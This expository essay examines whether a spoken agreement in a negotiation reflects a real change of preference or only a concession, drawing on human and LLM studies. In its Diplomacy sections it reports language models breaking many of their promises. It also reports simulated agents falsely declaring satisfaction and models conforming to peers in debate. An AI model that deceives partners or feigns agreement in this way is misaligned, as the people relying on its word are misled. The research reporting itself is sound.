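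- *Bait* is how much the recipient would gain by going along with the proposal if the sender kept the promise.
- *Switch* is how much worse off the recipient would be if they went along and the sender broke it.
- *Edge* is how much the sender would gain by getting the recipient to go along while following a different plan.

A classifier combined these numbers with the wording of each message. In a test on 1,000 messages that included 80 lies, it caught 19 lies and wrongly flagged one honest player. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, flagged nearly half of the messages as deceptive, and fewer than a tenth of those flags were correct. The classifier could recognise offers that were too good to be true, but not false excuses or false claims of friendship. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal that it could evaluate.

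Germany, the honest player it accused, had promised not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia but kept the promise. Keeping a promise like this is better evidence of commitment than keeping one that nobody would want to break.

Talk seems to matter for success in Diplomacy, even if it is a poor guide to who will keep a promise. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in human games, including discussing moves, building rapport, reasoning and apologising. Players who used any of the eight tended to gain more supply centres that year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation (0.24), followed by rapport (0.20). These correlations don't show that the messages caused the gains, because people in a strong position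 may have more partners to talk to, and players who write more have more chances to use every tactic.

Li and colleagues also had three small open models write replies in 1,000 of these negotiations. The models used a different mix of tactics from the human players and had particular trouble matching how people share personal thoughts and offer reassurance. Training them on 18,420 human messages from successful phases brought them closer to human style, but the researchers didn't test whether the trained models won more games or kept more promises. It makes sense to check a model's orders as well as its messages, because a model can learn to sound reassuring without becoming more reliable.

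### Whether AI players keep their word

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had general-purpose language models play France and used GPT-4o to identify the models' promises and check them against the orders that followed. Over eight games per model, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises on average and Kimi K2 broke 51%.

The models broke only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral, but 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units. A player can easily keep a promise to stay out of a war it has no interest in. Supporting an ally takes a unit away from other work, so a broken promise of support may show only that the player had a better use for the unit.

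Some of the broken promises may have been mistakes, because the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and Duffy and colleagues counted a failure to act as a broken promise. GPT-4o's judgments were only moderately consistent when the researchers repeated them at different settings. The models are also more than a year old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

A comparison by Duffy and colleagues suggests that talk can affect behavior even when promises aren't binding. OpenAI's o3 and Kimi K2 scored about the same when they could negotiate. When nobody could send messages, o3 scored clearly higher. The researchers suspect that good relations had made o3 reluctant to take territory from its friends. If so, an observer who ignored the conversation would have missed part of the reason for o3's restraint.

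### When everyone shares one conversation

Dev's team has one conversation and must choose one month. Whether the others need his agreement depends on the decision rule. In the harbour negotiation, for instance, five parties could pass a deal without the sixth party's agreement unless the sixth held a veto.

Other rules are possible too. *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026) describes software in which AI agents plan a trip together under a rule the user chooses. Suppose Dev and four colleagues each rate the current plan 6 out of 10, and a new plan gets 8 from each of the others but 2 from Dev. The group would adopt the new plan by majority vote or by comparing total scores (34 against 30). It would keep the current plan under unanimity or under the "least misery" rule, which compares each plan's lowest score (2 against 6).

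The decision rule also affects how much an observer can learn from Dev's yes. If the group can't choose June without him, refusing gets him his alternative, and he has reason to accept when u(June) + s ≥ d − P. But if his four colleagues can adopt June anyway, refusing gets him the June launch plus their displeasure. He then has reason to say yes when

u(June) + s ≥ u(June) − P, or simply s + P ≥ 0.

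This is true however much he dislikes June, unless he gets some satisfaction from voting against it. Once a majority has formed, his yes vote is almost no evidence of how he ranks the months. If the decision must be unanimous, his yes vote matters more, but the others also have more reason to pressure him or offer him favours.

The order in which people switch can help an observer find a coalition. Suppose Tom and Ana want June, Mira, Dev and Lee oppose it, and three votes are enough to decide. Mira switches first, and Dev and Lee follow. Mira's switch needs the most explanation because it created the majority, while Dev and Lee may have switched simply because they saw they had lost. Her switch also left Dev with one fewer ally, and Asch's participants resisted a group much better when they had an ally.

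Suppose the meeting then moves on to Mira's request for a larger budget. Tom and Ana opposed it last week, but they vote for it today. A side deal would explain both their change and Mira's. If they had always supported her budget, their votes would be little evidence of a deal. Good arguments might also have changed Mira's mind about June and her colleagues' minds about the budget. A single exchange can't rule that out, but coincidence becomes harder to believe if the three keep changing their positions in one another's favour on unrelated matters.

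### Which coalitions can last

Members may leave a coalition even when nobody's preferences have changed. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, set out three standard tests of stability, assuming that everyone belongs to exactly one group and cares only about who else is in it:

- A grouping is *Nash-stable* if nobody would rather join another group or be alone.
- It is *individually stable* if nobody can gain by moving without making someone in the group they join worse off.
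- It is *core-stable* if no set of people could all do better by forming a group of their own.

Sometimes no grouping is Nash-stable. For example, an expert programmer may prefer to work alone while a novice wants to work with her. The novice will want to join her if they work apart, and the expert will want to leave if they work together. But working apart passes the other two tests, because the novice's arrival would make the expert worse off and she would never agree to form a pair.

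Side deals can make a coalition unstable. Suppose three teams divide 100 hours of testing time by majority vote. The first two agree to take 50 hours each. The third then offers the first team 60 hours and keeps 40, so both gain. The second team can break up that pair with another offer. Whatever the division, the two teams with the smallest shares have at most 67 hours between them, so both could always gain by voting to split all 100 between themselves. An observer would see the teams change partners repeatedly, although each team only wanted more testing time throughout.

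Guo and colleagues tested six AI agents, two each running GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all 2024 models. The agents chose groups in which to answer questions. When asked only which group they preferred, they reached a Nash-stable grouping in 42% of trials. When told to compare the groups' skills and the effort of coordinating, they did so in 73%. They also gave the same preference when a question was repeated 86% of the time, up from 64%. Guo and colleagues conclude that stability depends more on consistent answers than on perfectly rational ones.

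By the printed payoff formula, however, each of these agents would get more than 0.5 by working alone, while each member of a pair with perfect skills would get only about 0.32. The only Nash-stable result should therefore be six agents working alone, yet the paper reports stable groups. It checked stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, so the 73% measures how often they said they were content to stay, not whether staying was in their interest.

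### A trip that everyone accepted

Kikuta's travel simulation shows how a group can reach consensus on a plan that some members dislike. In each meeting, three agents with different personalities and goals planned a one-day trip. Whenever one proposed an itinerary, the others voted on it. The group reached consensus only when all three, in turn, said they were satisfied with the current plan.

Kikuta ran 50 meetings in each of three conditions, using the model Qwen3.5-9B. The agents' preferences were aligned, mixed (with moderate, resolvable conflicts), or so opposed that at least one agent had to give something up. A language model then scored each agent's satisfaction with the plan from 1 to 10, based on that agent's goals. The *victim rate* is the share of agents with a score of 4 or less.

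| | Aligned | Mixed | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 10.3 | 12.1 | 25.9 |
| Average proposals | 2.3 | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| Meetings that reached consensus | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Average satisfaction | 8.93 | 8.39 | 7.13 |
| Victim rate | 0.7% | 1.3% | 11.3% |

When preferences conflicted, 47 of the 50 meetings reached consensus, but 17 of the 150 participants were victims. The three failed meetings had only nine participants, so at least eight victims had declared themselves satisfied. In one meeting, an agent named Elena made several proposals that the other two agents rejected. One of them, Jisoo, eventually urged her to conclude the meeting, and she gave in. Elena's satisfaction score was 3. Agents had instructions not to declare themselves satisfied merely because the others had or because the discussion was going in circles.

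In another meeting, the group twice rejected proposals from an agent called Noah. Leila then proposed an itinerary that included what he wanted. Camille made an ordinary concession, accepting the itinerary while remarking that the tea house visit was shorter than she would have liked.

The consensus rate also depends on the model. In a separate test with mixed preferences, meetings between GPT-5.4 mini agents reached consensus 80% of the time and took more than twice as many turns as meetings between Qwen3.5-9B agents, which reached consensus 100% of the time. We can't tell from these figures alone whether the GPT agents were worse at finding compromises or less willing to give in.

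The victim rate doesn't measure pressure either, because it leaves out what each participant could have had by refusing. If June is worth 3 out of 10 to Dev and no agreement is worth 2, he would count as a victim even though he freely made a sensible concession. If June is worth 6 and no agreement is worth 7, he might give in only because of the department head, but he would not count as a victim.

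### What a kept promise shows

A kept promise has the same weakness as a spoken yes as evidence of what people want. A colleague who sees Dev lend his testers in April learns that he is still committed, but not which of the four original explanations accounts for his commitment.

A party can also agree because its position is weak. In *Age of LLM* (2026), pairs of language models fought a war game in which a win was worth 3 points and a peace agreement gave each side 1. If a loss is worth nothing, a model should accept peace only when its chance of winning is below one in three. The models rejected or ignored 13 of 14 peace proposals, and the one that accepted was losing. Its acceptance reflected its weak position, but it presumably would still have preferred to win.

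A kept promise is better evidence of a player's honesty when the player would have gained by breaking it. Suppose half of all players always keep their promises. The other half always do so when it suits them, but only one time in five when it doesn't. If Austria keeps ten promises that it had no reason to break, the chance that it always keeps its word is still 50%. If it keeps one promise when it would have gained by attacking, the chance rises to 83%. Even then, Austria may have held back because it feared revenge later in the game.

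A broken promise is ambiguous too, because someone who sees only the orders can't tell a lie from a later change of plan. Suppose Austria promises the same army to both Italy and Russia. If it then lets Italy down, it may have lied from the start, or it may have been sincere until Russia made a better offer. Peskov's players could mark a message as a lie because they knew what they intended when they wrote it.

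Supporters of this view can reply that people often need to know only whether a partner is committed. Italy has to decide whether to leave Venice undefended, and Venice is equally safe whether Austria stays away out of friendship or fear. Likewise, the manager of the June launch needs testers, whatever Dev thinks of launching in June.

This reply works well for decisions that depend on what a partner will do soon. It is weaker for decisions further ahead, such as next year's launch month, because Dev's loyal work this year doesn't show how long his reasons will last or how he ranks the options.

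## Whether a transcript alone can show the difference

If a transcript is the only record of Dev's meeting, people who read "All right, June" as a bargaining move and people who read it as a change of mind could both look for support in the transcript. People who hold the other two views would want outside evidence, such as a secret vote or Dev's later conduct.

Programs called *preference trackers* read such transcripts and update a record of each participant's apparent preferences turn by turn, usually from the participants' words alone.

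### How a tracker reads a meeting

In *PROMEDIATE*, Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) built a tracker to test AI mediators. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the parties in six exercises from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. In one, a hospital committee decides when doctors must consult a colleague before prescribing a drug.

The tracker starts with each party's assigned ranking of the options. After every remark, GPT-4.1 checks which topics the speaker mentioned and writes a short description of the speaker's attitude to each. The new description replaces the old one, and descriptions of topics the speaker didn't mention stay the same.

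GPT-4.1 then compares the descriptions for each pair of parties and scores their agreement from 0 to 1 on five dimensions: shared goals, common understanding, agreement on terms, tone and willingness to compromise, and shared decision making. The pair's score is the average of the five, and the group's score is the average over all pairs.

Suppose Dev wants to launch in September, and Tom and Ana want June. Tom and Ana score 0.9 with each other and Dev scores 0.3 with each of them, so the group's average score is 0.5. When Dev says "All right, June," the tracker replaces "wants September" with "accepts June". If his score with each colleague rises to 0.8, the group's average rises to 0.83. If he doesn't mention the launch month again, "accepts June" stays in the record until the end of the meeting.

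The result would be the same whether Dev was conceding, had changed his mind, had made a side deal or was afraid of the department head. Because tone affects the score, the tracker could even score a pressured yes above a sincere one. In the table, which uses invented scores, a frightened Dev says he is happy to go with June, while a Dev who now prefers June but is annoyed at having lost the argument accepts it curtly.

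| Dimension | Pressured but cheerful | Persuaded but curt |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goals | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Common understanding | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Agreement on terms | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tone and willingness | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Shared decision making | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.72 |

Liu and colleagues relied on speech because people's private states can differ from the attitudes others perceive, and because new options often come up during a conversation. A mediator deciding when to step in may need only the stated positions. But in their instructions to GPT-4.1 for the scoring step, Liu and colleagues call the extracted descriptions "mental states", which is a much larger claim.

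Also, the tracker's first entries come from the parties' private rankings, while later ones come from what they say in public, so measured consensus can rise even if nobody's ranking changes. In negotiations without a mediator, it rose by 18.7 percentage points when the parties were told to be accommodating and by 6.8 when they were told to compete in the same exercises. Accommodating parties may have been easier to persuade, or they may have conceded more without being persuaded.

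The researchers also tried to track preferences directly, by estimating how strongly each party preferred one option to another. They found no clear trend and suggest that new options complicated the tracking and that the changes were too subtle to measure. Another possibility is that the parties were mostly conceding, in which case their rankings would have shown no trend.

### What the accuracy figures measure

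Human annotators checked 200 of the extracted attitudes against the conversations and judged 83.5% of them correct, 11% wrong and the rest uncertain. In another test, annotators decided which of two passages from the same negotiation showed more agreement, and their answers matched the tracker's scores 91% of the time.

These figures are good evidence that the tracker can follow what people say. They don't show that it can distinguish a concession from a preference change, because the annotators, like the tracker, had only the words to go on. Under their guidelines, if one speaker makes a proposal and another says "I totally agree", the proposal counts as the second speaker's attitude. For the comparison of passages, the guidelines listed a collaborative tone and willingness to accept terms as signs of agreement. Dev could meet these standards whether he had conceded or changed his mind.

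If 100 people said "All right, June" and only 20 of them now preferred June, annotators would still mark a tracker correct for recording "accepts June" for all 100. A reader who took "accepts" to mean "prefers" would be wrong about the other 80, and hiring more annotators wouldn't expose the mistake.

The simulation could have provided a harder test. Each party generated private thoughts at every turn, and only the most motivated party spoke. Comparing the extracted attitudes with those thoughts might have revealed some cases in which a party accepted an option it still ranked lower.

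### A traveller who gave way

*MIND* (Do, Yoon and Jung, 2026) describes a shift that could be either a concession or a preference change. In its system, GPT-4.1 mini agents plan a trip by voting on one item at a time. Each agent has a preferred value for every item and a number from 1 to 10 for how much the item matters to it. The agents can't see one another's numbers, but they can guess them because each agent speaks more firmly about items that matter more to it.

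In one negotiation, the proposer's preference was for accommodation with a review score of 4.0, with an importance of 6 out of 10. A voter whose preference was 3.5, with an importance of 5, disagreed. The proposer kept its proposal and said that quality was important for the group's comfort. The voter estimated the importance to the proposer at 7 and then agreed, saying that the group could find a good option that met its expectations. According to Do and colleagues, the voter switched after realizing that the proposer was persistent, "demonstrating fluid preference adaptation".

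This description has some support. The proposer gave a reason, and the voter seemed to accept it. The agents are also instructed to maximize the group's satisfaction, not just their own. If the voter shares that goal, learning that someone else cares more about the review score could lead it to rank 4.0 above 3.5. The voter had also chosen a strategy of "compromise", which under its instructions should have led it to vote against the proposal and suggest a middle value, so its vote wasn't automatic.

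But the voter may still have wanted 3.5 and given way. The instructions require an agent with a mild preference to yield when others sound firm, and they class an importance of 5 as mild and 7 as firm. They also call it a failure of logic for an agent to insist on its own value after judging that the other side cares more, which puts some pressure on the voter to agree. The proposer's persistence showed how much it cared but didn't make a hotel with a score of 4.0 any better for the voter. The satisfaction measure that Do and colleagues use also compares the result with each agent's original value, and by that measure the voter got nothing from this item.

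Reading the voter's remark as a concession fits the system better, but someone who saw only the remark could easily think that the proposer had persuaded the voter. The instructions forbid voters to use words about importance or tone in their messages, so a voter that yielded because the proposer sounded firm had to say something else.

Tone carried some information. In 359 guesses, agents came within two points of the true importance 90.2% of the time and within one point 67.7% of the time. But the designers had told the agents to match their tone to the importance of the item. People don't always sound as firm as they feel, and a negotiator may gain by sounding firmer. Two points is also a generous margin, since a guess of 7 is within two points of every value from 5 to 9.

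### Agreement that changes while answers stay the same

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, could compare AI models' replies with answers that the other models never saw. Committees of two or three models debated 50 survey questions about political and social issues. With each reply, a model recorded its current answer to the survey question and how far it agreed with the message it was replying to. It was also instructed to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

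Models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies under friendly instructions, depending on the committee, and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. But in two-member debates, they changed their answers from one turn to the next only 4.1% to 5.2% of the time. Someone who tracked only reported agreement would have seen large swings, caused mostly by the instructions about tone.

Another model, given only the text, sometimes rated replies as showing more agreement than the speakers reported. When a speaker labelled its own reply as leaning towards agreement, the model rated it as strong agreement 19% to 28% of the time.

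Agreement is much better evidence that a model has changed its answer when it follows an objection. Roughly two thirds of the switches came when a model agreed with another model's objection. When that agreement was strong, the model always switched in committees of models from one family and switched 55% of the time in mixed committees, though these rates come from only 55 turns in all. When a model agreed strongly with a peer that already strongly agreed with it, it switched less than 1% of the time.

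Dev also said yes after a disagreement, but Qian's models had little reason to concede. They didn't have to settle on one answer, and unlike Dev, they lost nothing by continuing to disagree.

One exchange shows what a change of mind can look like in text. Asked whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, GPT-5.6 Terra first chose "not a moral issue". Another model, Inkling, argued that the question usually concerns people and their relationships, not an abstract trait. Terra called this point persuasive, explained why it affected the answer, and switched to "morally acceptable". It also repeated most of its earlier view, so its understanding of the question had changed more than its moral opinion. In a debate about university education, Inkling accepted two corrections to its reasoning but kept its answer, which shows that a participant can accept an argument without changing the ranking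 it was meant to support.

### Why reluctance is a weak clue

Research on conversation gives us reason to doubt that people who have changed their minds say so readily while people who are only giving in hesitate.

In 1984, the conversation analyst Anita Pomerantz described how people tend to agree with one another's assessments quickly and plainly, and to delay or soften disagreement. Conversation analysts call this way of talking a "preference for agreement", whatever the speakers privately prefer. A quick, cheerful yes may only be an example of this pattern.

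The pattern can change once an argument starts. *Disagreement and concession in disputes* (Kotthoff, 1993), a study of German and Anglo-American disputes, found that after people have openly disagreed, others expect them to defend their positions. Speakers usually move towards a concession in steps and show reluctance. If a speaker shifts suddenly, listeners may think the speaker can't defend their opinion.

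Kotthoff defines a concession as agreeing on the central issue after disagreeing about it, so her term covers both people who have changed their minds and people who haven't. Both have reason to hesitate. If Dev now prefers June, he may not want to look inconsistent, so he might begin with "Well, I suppose there's something in that," but he could use the same words if he still wanted September.

### Recording commitments

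A tracker can avoid some of these mistakes by recording only the preferences that speakers commit themselves to in public. *Commitments to Preferences in Dialogue* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2011) describes a method for doing this, applied to conversations in which two people arrange a meeting. In one, the first speaker suggests meeting next week, the second rules out Thursday and Friday, and the first says, "So perhaps Monday?" The method records Monday as acceptable to the first speaker, who may still prefer Friday.

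The method also distinguishes two ways of dropping an option. If someone offers the 27th and then remembers a seminar, the method reverses their recorded preference for that date. But if two people want to meet next week and find no time when both are free, it drops that week from the plan without recording that either of them likes it less. If Dev concedes, he gives up September in a similar way.

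A transcript can also record what a preference depends on. Someone who says they want to go to the mall to eat may not want to go there after lunch. When Dev says, "If they're launching in August, then June," instead of just "All right, June," the record can link his support for June to the August launch, and his colleagues will know to ask him again if the rumour turns out to be false.

Cadilhac and colleagues tested the method on three new conversations. Three annotators agreed with the method 75.6% of the time about which preferences each remark expressed, and with one another only 77.9% of the time, even though these were friendly conversations about diaries.

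In *Commitments, Beliefs and Intentions in Dialogue*, Asher and Lascarides propose a logic in which we normally infer that people privately believe what they publicly commit to, but drop the inference when other evidence contradicts it.

They compare two speakers who reverse themselves. One says that it is raining, hears that it isn't, and replies, "Oh, you're right." The other privately tells a friend that somebody is stupid, then calls the same person smart when that person can hear. The first speaker withdraws a claim when corrected, while the second contradicts himself without withdrawing anything. The friend can therefore tell that the second speaker is being insincere, but not which remark he believes, if either.

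A tracker therefore needs a record of who was listening. If Dev argued for September until the department head walked in, the time of her arrival is important evidence, but a transcript of only the words would leave it out.

### Signs that might help

A verbal sign is useful if people who have changed their minds produce it more often than people who haven't. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the sign = odds before × P(sign | preference change) / P(sign | no preference change)

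Without measurements of this ratio in ordinary meetings, we can judge each sign only by asking who else would have reason to show it.

A stated reason helps show the difference if it concerns the merits of the option. "A rival is launching in August" suggests a preference change more than "We've been here for three hours" does. Reasons about the meeting itself suggest a concession or tiredness. In another MIND negotiation, a proposer accepted a lower restaurant rating, saying it might not fully meet the group's wishes but consensus would save time. But people often look for a respectable reason after giving in to pressure, and an AI agent may give a reason only because its instructions require one.

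If Dev defends June when Lee objects to it, that is somewhat better evidence, because he could have kept quiet. But he may feel he has to stand by what he agreed to. And if he first defends June on Friday, he may have come to like it only since Monday's meeting, as people sometimes do after arguing for something.

He would give stronger evidence of a real change if he applied the new view to other choices without being asked. Suppose he suggests also bringing forward an unrelated product to get ahead of the same rival. The June agreement doesn't require this, so he has little reason to suggest it unless he takes the news seriously. Moving the advertising for the June launch would be much weaker evidence, since anyone who had agreed to June would have to do that. A change of ranking that comes from sympathy for the support staff would show up in different choices, such as next year's holiday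 rota.

Vague hedging ("I suppose", "maybe you're right") doesn't help much, for the reasons Kotthoff's findings suggest. A specific reservation is more useful. "I still think September is better, but I can live with June" is close to a direct statement that the speaker is conceding. Even this could be tactical, because someone who seems to give something up can ask for a favour later. ICAR's dictionary entry *Concession* notes that such a move can be an "orderly retreat" made in the hope that the opponent will do the same on another point.

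Bare assent, such as "All right, June," should hardly change an observer's estimate of whether the speaker conceded or changed preference, because it states a position without the reason for it. Silence is even less informative, since a silent person may agree, object, or not have been listening. A tracker that carries forward each person's last position can easily make silence look like continued support.

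An observer should note repeated requests before someone yields and check what each one contained. If Dev's colleagues gave him a new fact each time, they may have persuaded him. If they asked the same thing five times, it is more likely that he gave in to pressure or tiredness, or made a sensible concession near a deadline. The transcript may not show which of these happened, and it won't show a private message that the department head sent Dev just before he agreed.

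### What a tracker could report

An observer can use these signs to estimate the probability that someone has changed their mind. Suppose that, before reading the transcript, the observer thinks there is a 20% chance that Dev now prefers June, or odds of 1 to 4. If people who have changed their minds are three times as likely to cite a fact about the rival than people who are only conceding, Dev's citing one raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. If he then suggests moving the unrelated product, and that is four times as likely after a real change, the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. This calculation assumes that the two signs are independent once we know whether he changed his mind. Talkative people may produce both, so 75% is probably too high.

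If Dev said only "All right, June," the estimate would stay close to 20%. The tracker should then record that he accepted June after arguing for September, and flag the entry for follow-up if anyone is likely to rely on it as evidence of what he wants.

To test whether a classifier can do better, researchers would need labels that don't come from the transcript. They would have to record each participant's private ranking of the options before and after the discussion, how much the participant valued ending without an agreement, any favours promised, and what the participant expected to lose by refusing. The two rankings could show a change of preference, but they couldn't distinguish a plain concession from a side deal or agreement under pressure. The data should include many people who used nearly the same words for different reasons.

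Accuracy alone would be a poor measure of success. If positions change in 5% of comparisons, roughly the rate that Qian found, a program that always outputs "no change" is right 95% of the time. At the same rate, a classifier that catches 80% of the real changes and wrongly flags 10% of the other cases would find 40 of the 50 changes in 1,000 comparisons and raise 95 false alarms. Only about 30% of its flags would be correct.

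Simulations could easily supply some of the data, because researchers can assign the agents' preferences and record their answers at every turn. But a classifier trained on MIND's conversations might learn how agents talk when they are instructed to yield, and people may talk differently when they yield. The test set should therefore include real meetings, with groups and topics that the classifier has not seen. Human readers should also try to classify the same transcripts. If neither they nor the classifier can do better than a guess based on how common concessions and real changes of preference are, the transcripts probably don't contain enough information to distinguish the two.

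## What private and repeated questions reveal

Somebody could simply take Dev aside after the meeting and ask him why he said yes. If he answers honestly, three questions are enough to tell the four original stories apart:

1. Which month do you think is best?
2. Would you take June over no decision if refusing cost you nothing?
3. Would you still take June if nobody had promised you anything?

The numbers in brackets compare the value of saying yes with the value of refusing.

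| Story | Best month | June if refusing were free? | June without any promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | September | Yes (60, 40) | Yes (60, 40) |
| Preference change | June | Yes (90, 70) | Yes (90, 70) |
| Agreement under pressure | September | No (60, 70) | Yes (60, 40) |
| Side deal | September | Yes (85, 70) | No (60, 70) |

The second question removes the department head's displeasure but leaves any promised favour in place, and the third does the opposite. The person asking has to make this clear, because if Dev imagines neither pressure nor favours, he will answer no to the second question in the side-deal story too.

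Mixed motives are harder to identify. If the favour and the pressure are each worth 6 to Dev and he needs both, he says no to the second and third questions, which is the correct result. But if each is worth 12, with his alternative still at 70, either is enough on its own. He then says yes both times (72 against 70, then 60 against 58) and looks like someone making a plain concession. He would say no to a fourth question, about June with neither the favour nor the pressure, and that would reveal the difference.

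The questions also can't distinguish the Dev who half-believes the rumour about the rival from the Dev who conceded for lack of a good alternative. The first values September at 80 and June at 72, and both answer "September, yes, yes". Only an answer from before the meeting would show that the rumour mattered to the first Dev. June was worth 60 to him then, so he would have said no to the second question.

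### When the answers are unreliable

People give inconsistent answers even when they have no reason to lie. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, had students rank fifteen art prints twice in one session. The second time, 23% reversed the order of the two prints they had first placed seventh and ninth. If a student independently misorders such a pair with probability e in each ranking, the two rankings disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so a 23% reversal rate implies that e is about 13%.

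We can borrow that 13% as the chance that Dev names the wrong month, though it is probably too high for months that he values 40 points apart. For the other two questions, assume that people who should say yes say no 10% of the time. People who should say no say yes 30% of the time, because they are afraid or would rather not mention a favour. Each story's probability is then

P(story | answers) ∝ P(story) × P(answer 1 | story) × P(answer 2 | story) × P(answer 3 | story)

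This example starts with a 20% chance that Dev now prefers June and divides the rest as in the table's second column. If he answers "September, no, yes", the pressured story scores 0.25 × 0.87 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.137 and the concession story scores 0.40 × 0.87 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.031. The scores for all four stories add up to 0.175, so the probability of pressure is 0.137 / 0.175, or 78%.

| Story | Before asking | September, no, yes | September, yes, yes | June, yes, yes |
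|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | 40% | 18% | 71% | 21% |
| Preference change | 20% | 1% | 5% | 72% |
| Agreement under pressure | 25% | 78% | 15% | 4% |
| Side deal | 15% | 2% | 9% | 3% |

If Dev says no to the second question, the probability of pressure rises from 25% to 78%, but if he says yes, it falls only to 15%. This is because a frightened person has a reason to say yes, while few people who felt no pressure have a reason to say no. The calculation treats the three errors as independent, which is optimistic because Dev may distort all his answers if he doubts they will stay private.

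### Ballots before and after the meeting

An organiser who asks the same questions before and after a meeting can see whether Dev changed his ranking or had preferred June all along and argued for September as a tactic. Deliberative Polling does this with confidential questionnaires, whereas the jurors in Waters and Hans's study reported their own verdicts only after the trial.

People can choose their votes privately and still have to show them to the group. *Documentless Assessments Using Nominal Group Interviews* (2026) describes interviews in which staff judge how consistently their organisation follows a practice. Each person privately selects a card, and everyone reveals their cards at the same time. This stops an employee from copying the department head's card, but the head still sees the employee's card, so the employee could still face consequences for disagreeing.

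Even when ballots are truly secret, a change between them doesn't show that the discussion caused it. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), Hao, Wu and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions. On the questions where the copies disagreed, 37% of answers changed when a copy reconsidered without seeing the others' answers, and 47% changed when it saw them. Comparing only the before and after answers would have credited the group with many changes that could have happened without it.

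The group had an effect of its own. Of the answers GPT-4o kept after reconsidering, it changed 29% to match another copy's answer once it saw that answer. GPT-4o is an old model, and the rate of change without a group varies widely, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus, so researchers have to measure it for each model.

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) generates an agent's public and off-the-record survey answers separately. Because a model's output varies from one run to the next, a small gap between the two answers isn't enough to show that the audience made a difference.

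### A preference change that never happened

Unreliable answers can even make preferences appear to change in a predictable direction. Suppose 100 people each rate June and September at 7 out of 10, but half of them really value June at 8 and September at 6, and the other half value them the other way round. Their values never change. Each person then chooses the month they really prefer. When they rate the months again and the errors average out, the chosen month scores 8 and the rejected month 6. Choosing a month seems to have made people like it more, although they preferred it all along. If a fifth of them choose the wrong month by mistake, the averages are 7.6 and 6.4, so the apparent change is smaller but still there.

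Chen and Risen identified this problem in the *free-choice paradigm*, the standard experiment on whether choosing changes preferences. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated such experiments with participants whose preferences never changed, and still found an apparent change after difficult choices. When both options were unattractive, most of the apparent change was a rise in the chosen option's rating. Shultz and colleagues' poster experiment showed the same pattern, so the experiment is weak evidence that people come to like what they accept in a concession.

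Chen and Risen removed the artefact by varying when participants made their choice. One group ranked the prints, chose between the seventh and the ninth, and ranked them again. A control group ranked the prints twice before choosing. Any change between the control group's two rankings can't be an effect of choosing, because its members hadn't chosen yet.

In the first study, with 80 people, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places in the usual order and by 1.75 places in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second study, 100 people expected to receive the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places in the usual order and by 0.94 in the control group. Choosing might explain this difference of about one place, which fell just short of statistical significance.

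Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, argue that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is wrong as stated, though part of it can be saved. The control groups' answers still shifted before they chose, so experimenters need the correction whether or not the proof holds. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 later studies that made such corrections, with 2,191 participants in total, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. Choosing does seem to change what people want, but by less than the older experiments suggested.

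A survey of Dev's colleagues could have the same problem. If an organiser looks only at people who said yes to June, many of them will have liked June better from the start than their first rating indicated. Their second rating will tend to be higher even if the meeting persuaded nobody. To correct for this, the organiser can ask a random half of the participants for their second rating just before the meeting and the other half just after it. Among those who say yes, a larger rise in the group asked afterwards is evidence that the meeting changed something.

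### How long a shift lasts

Researchers often ask again later, assuming that a real change of mind should last. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* states the usual rule that a temporary shift is public compliance and a lasting one is private acceptance.

Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014), in *Conformity to the opinions of other people*, measured how quickly such shifts fade. The Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days* describes the procedure. Chinese college students rated the attractiveness of 280 photographed faces on an eight-point scale, and after each rating they saw the supposed average rating from 200 other students. They rated the faces again after one day, three days, seven days or three months. Their new ratings leaned towards the group's for up to three days, but no longer.

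Huang, Kendrick and Yu conclude that the students' private views had changed for a short time, because public compliance wouldn't have lasted for days. The usual rule might count this as compliance, since the shift disappeared, but their reading is more plausible. The students had received a number without any reason for it, so they had little to remember that could sustain the new opinion.

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a much longer follow-up, of a Deliberative Poll about American politics. The researchers brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019 and surveyed a control group of 844 who stayed at home. The participants' opinions on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties shifted considerably over the weekend. The average Republican and the average Democrat moved significantly closer together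 on 20 of them.

Ten months later most of the shift had gone, and the rest could no longer be distinguished from changes in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think this is to be expected, because people forget what they heard, go back to their usual friends and news sources, and learn about new events. The fading doesn't mean that participants misreported their opinions in Dallas.

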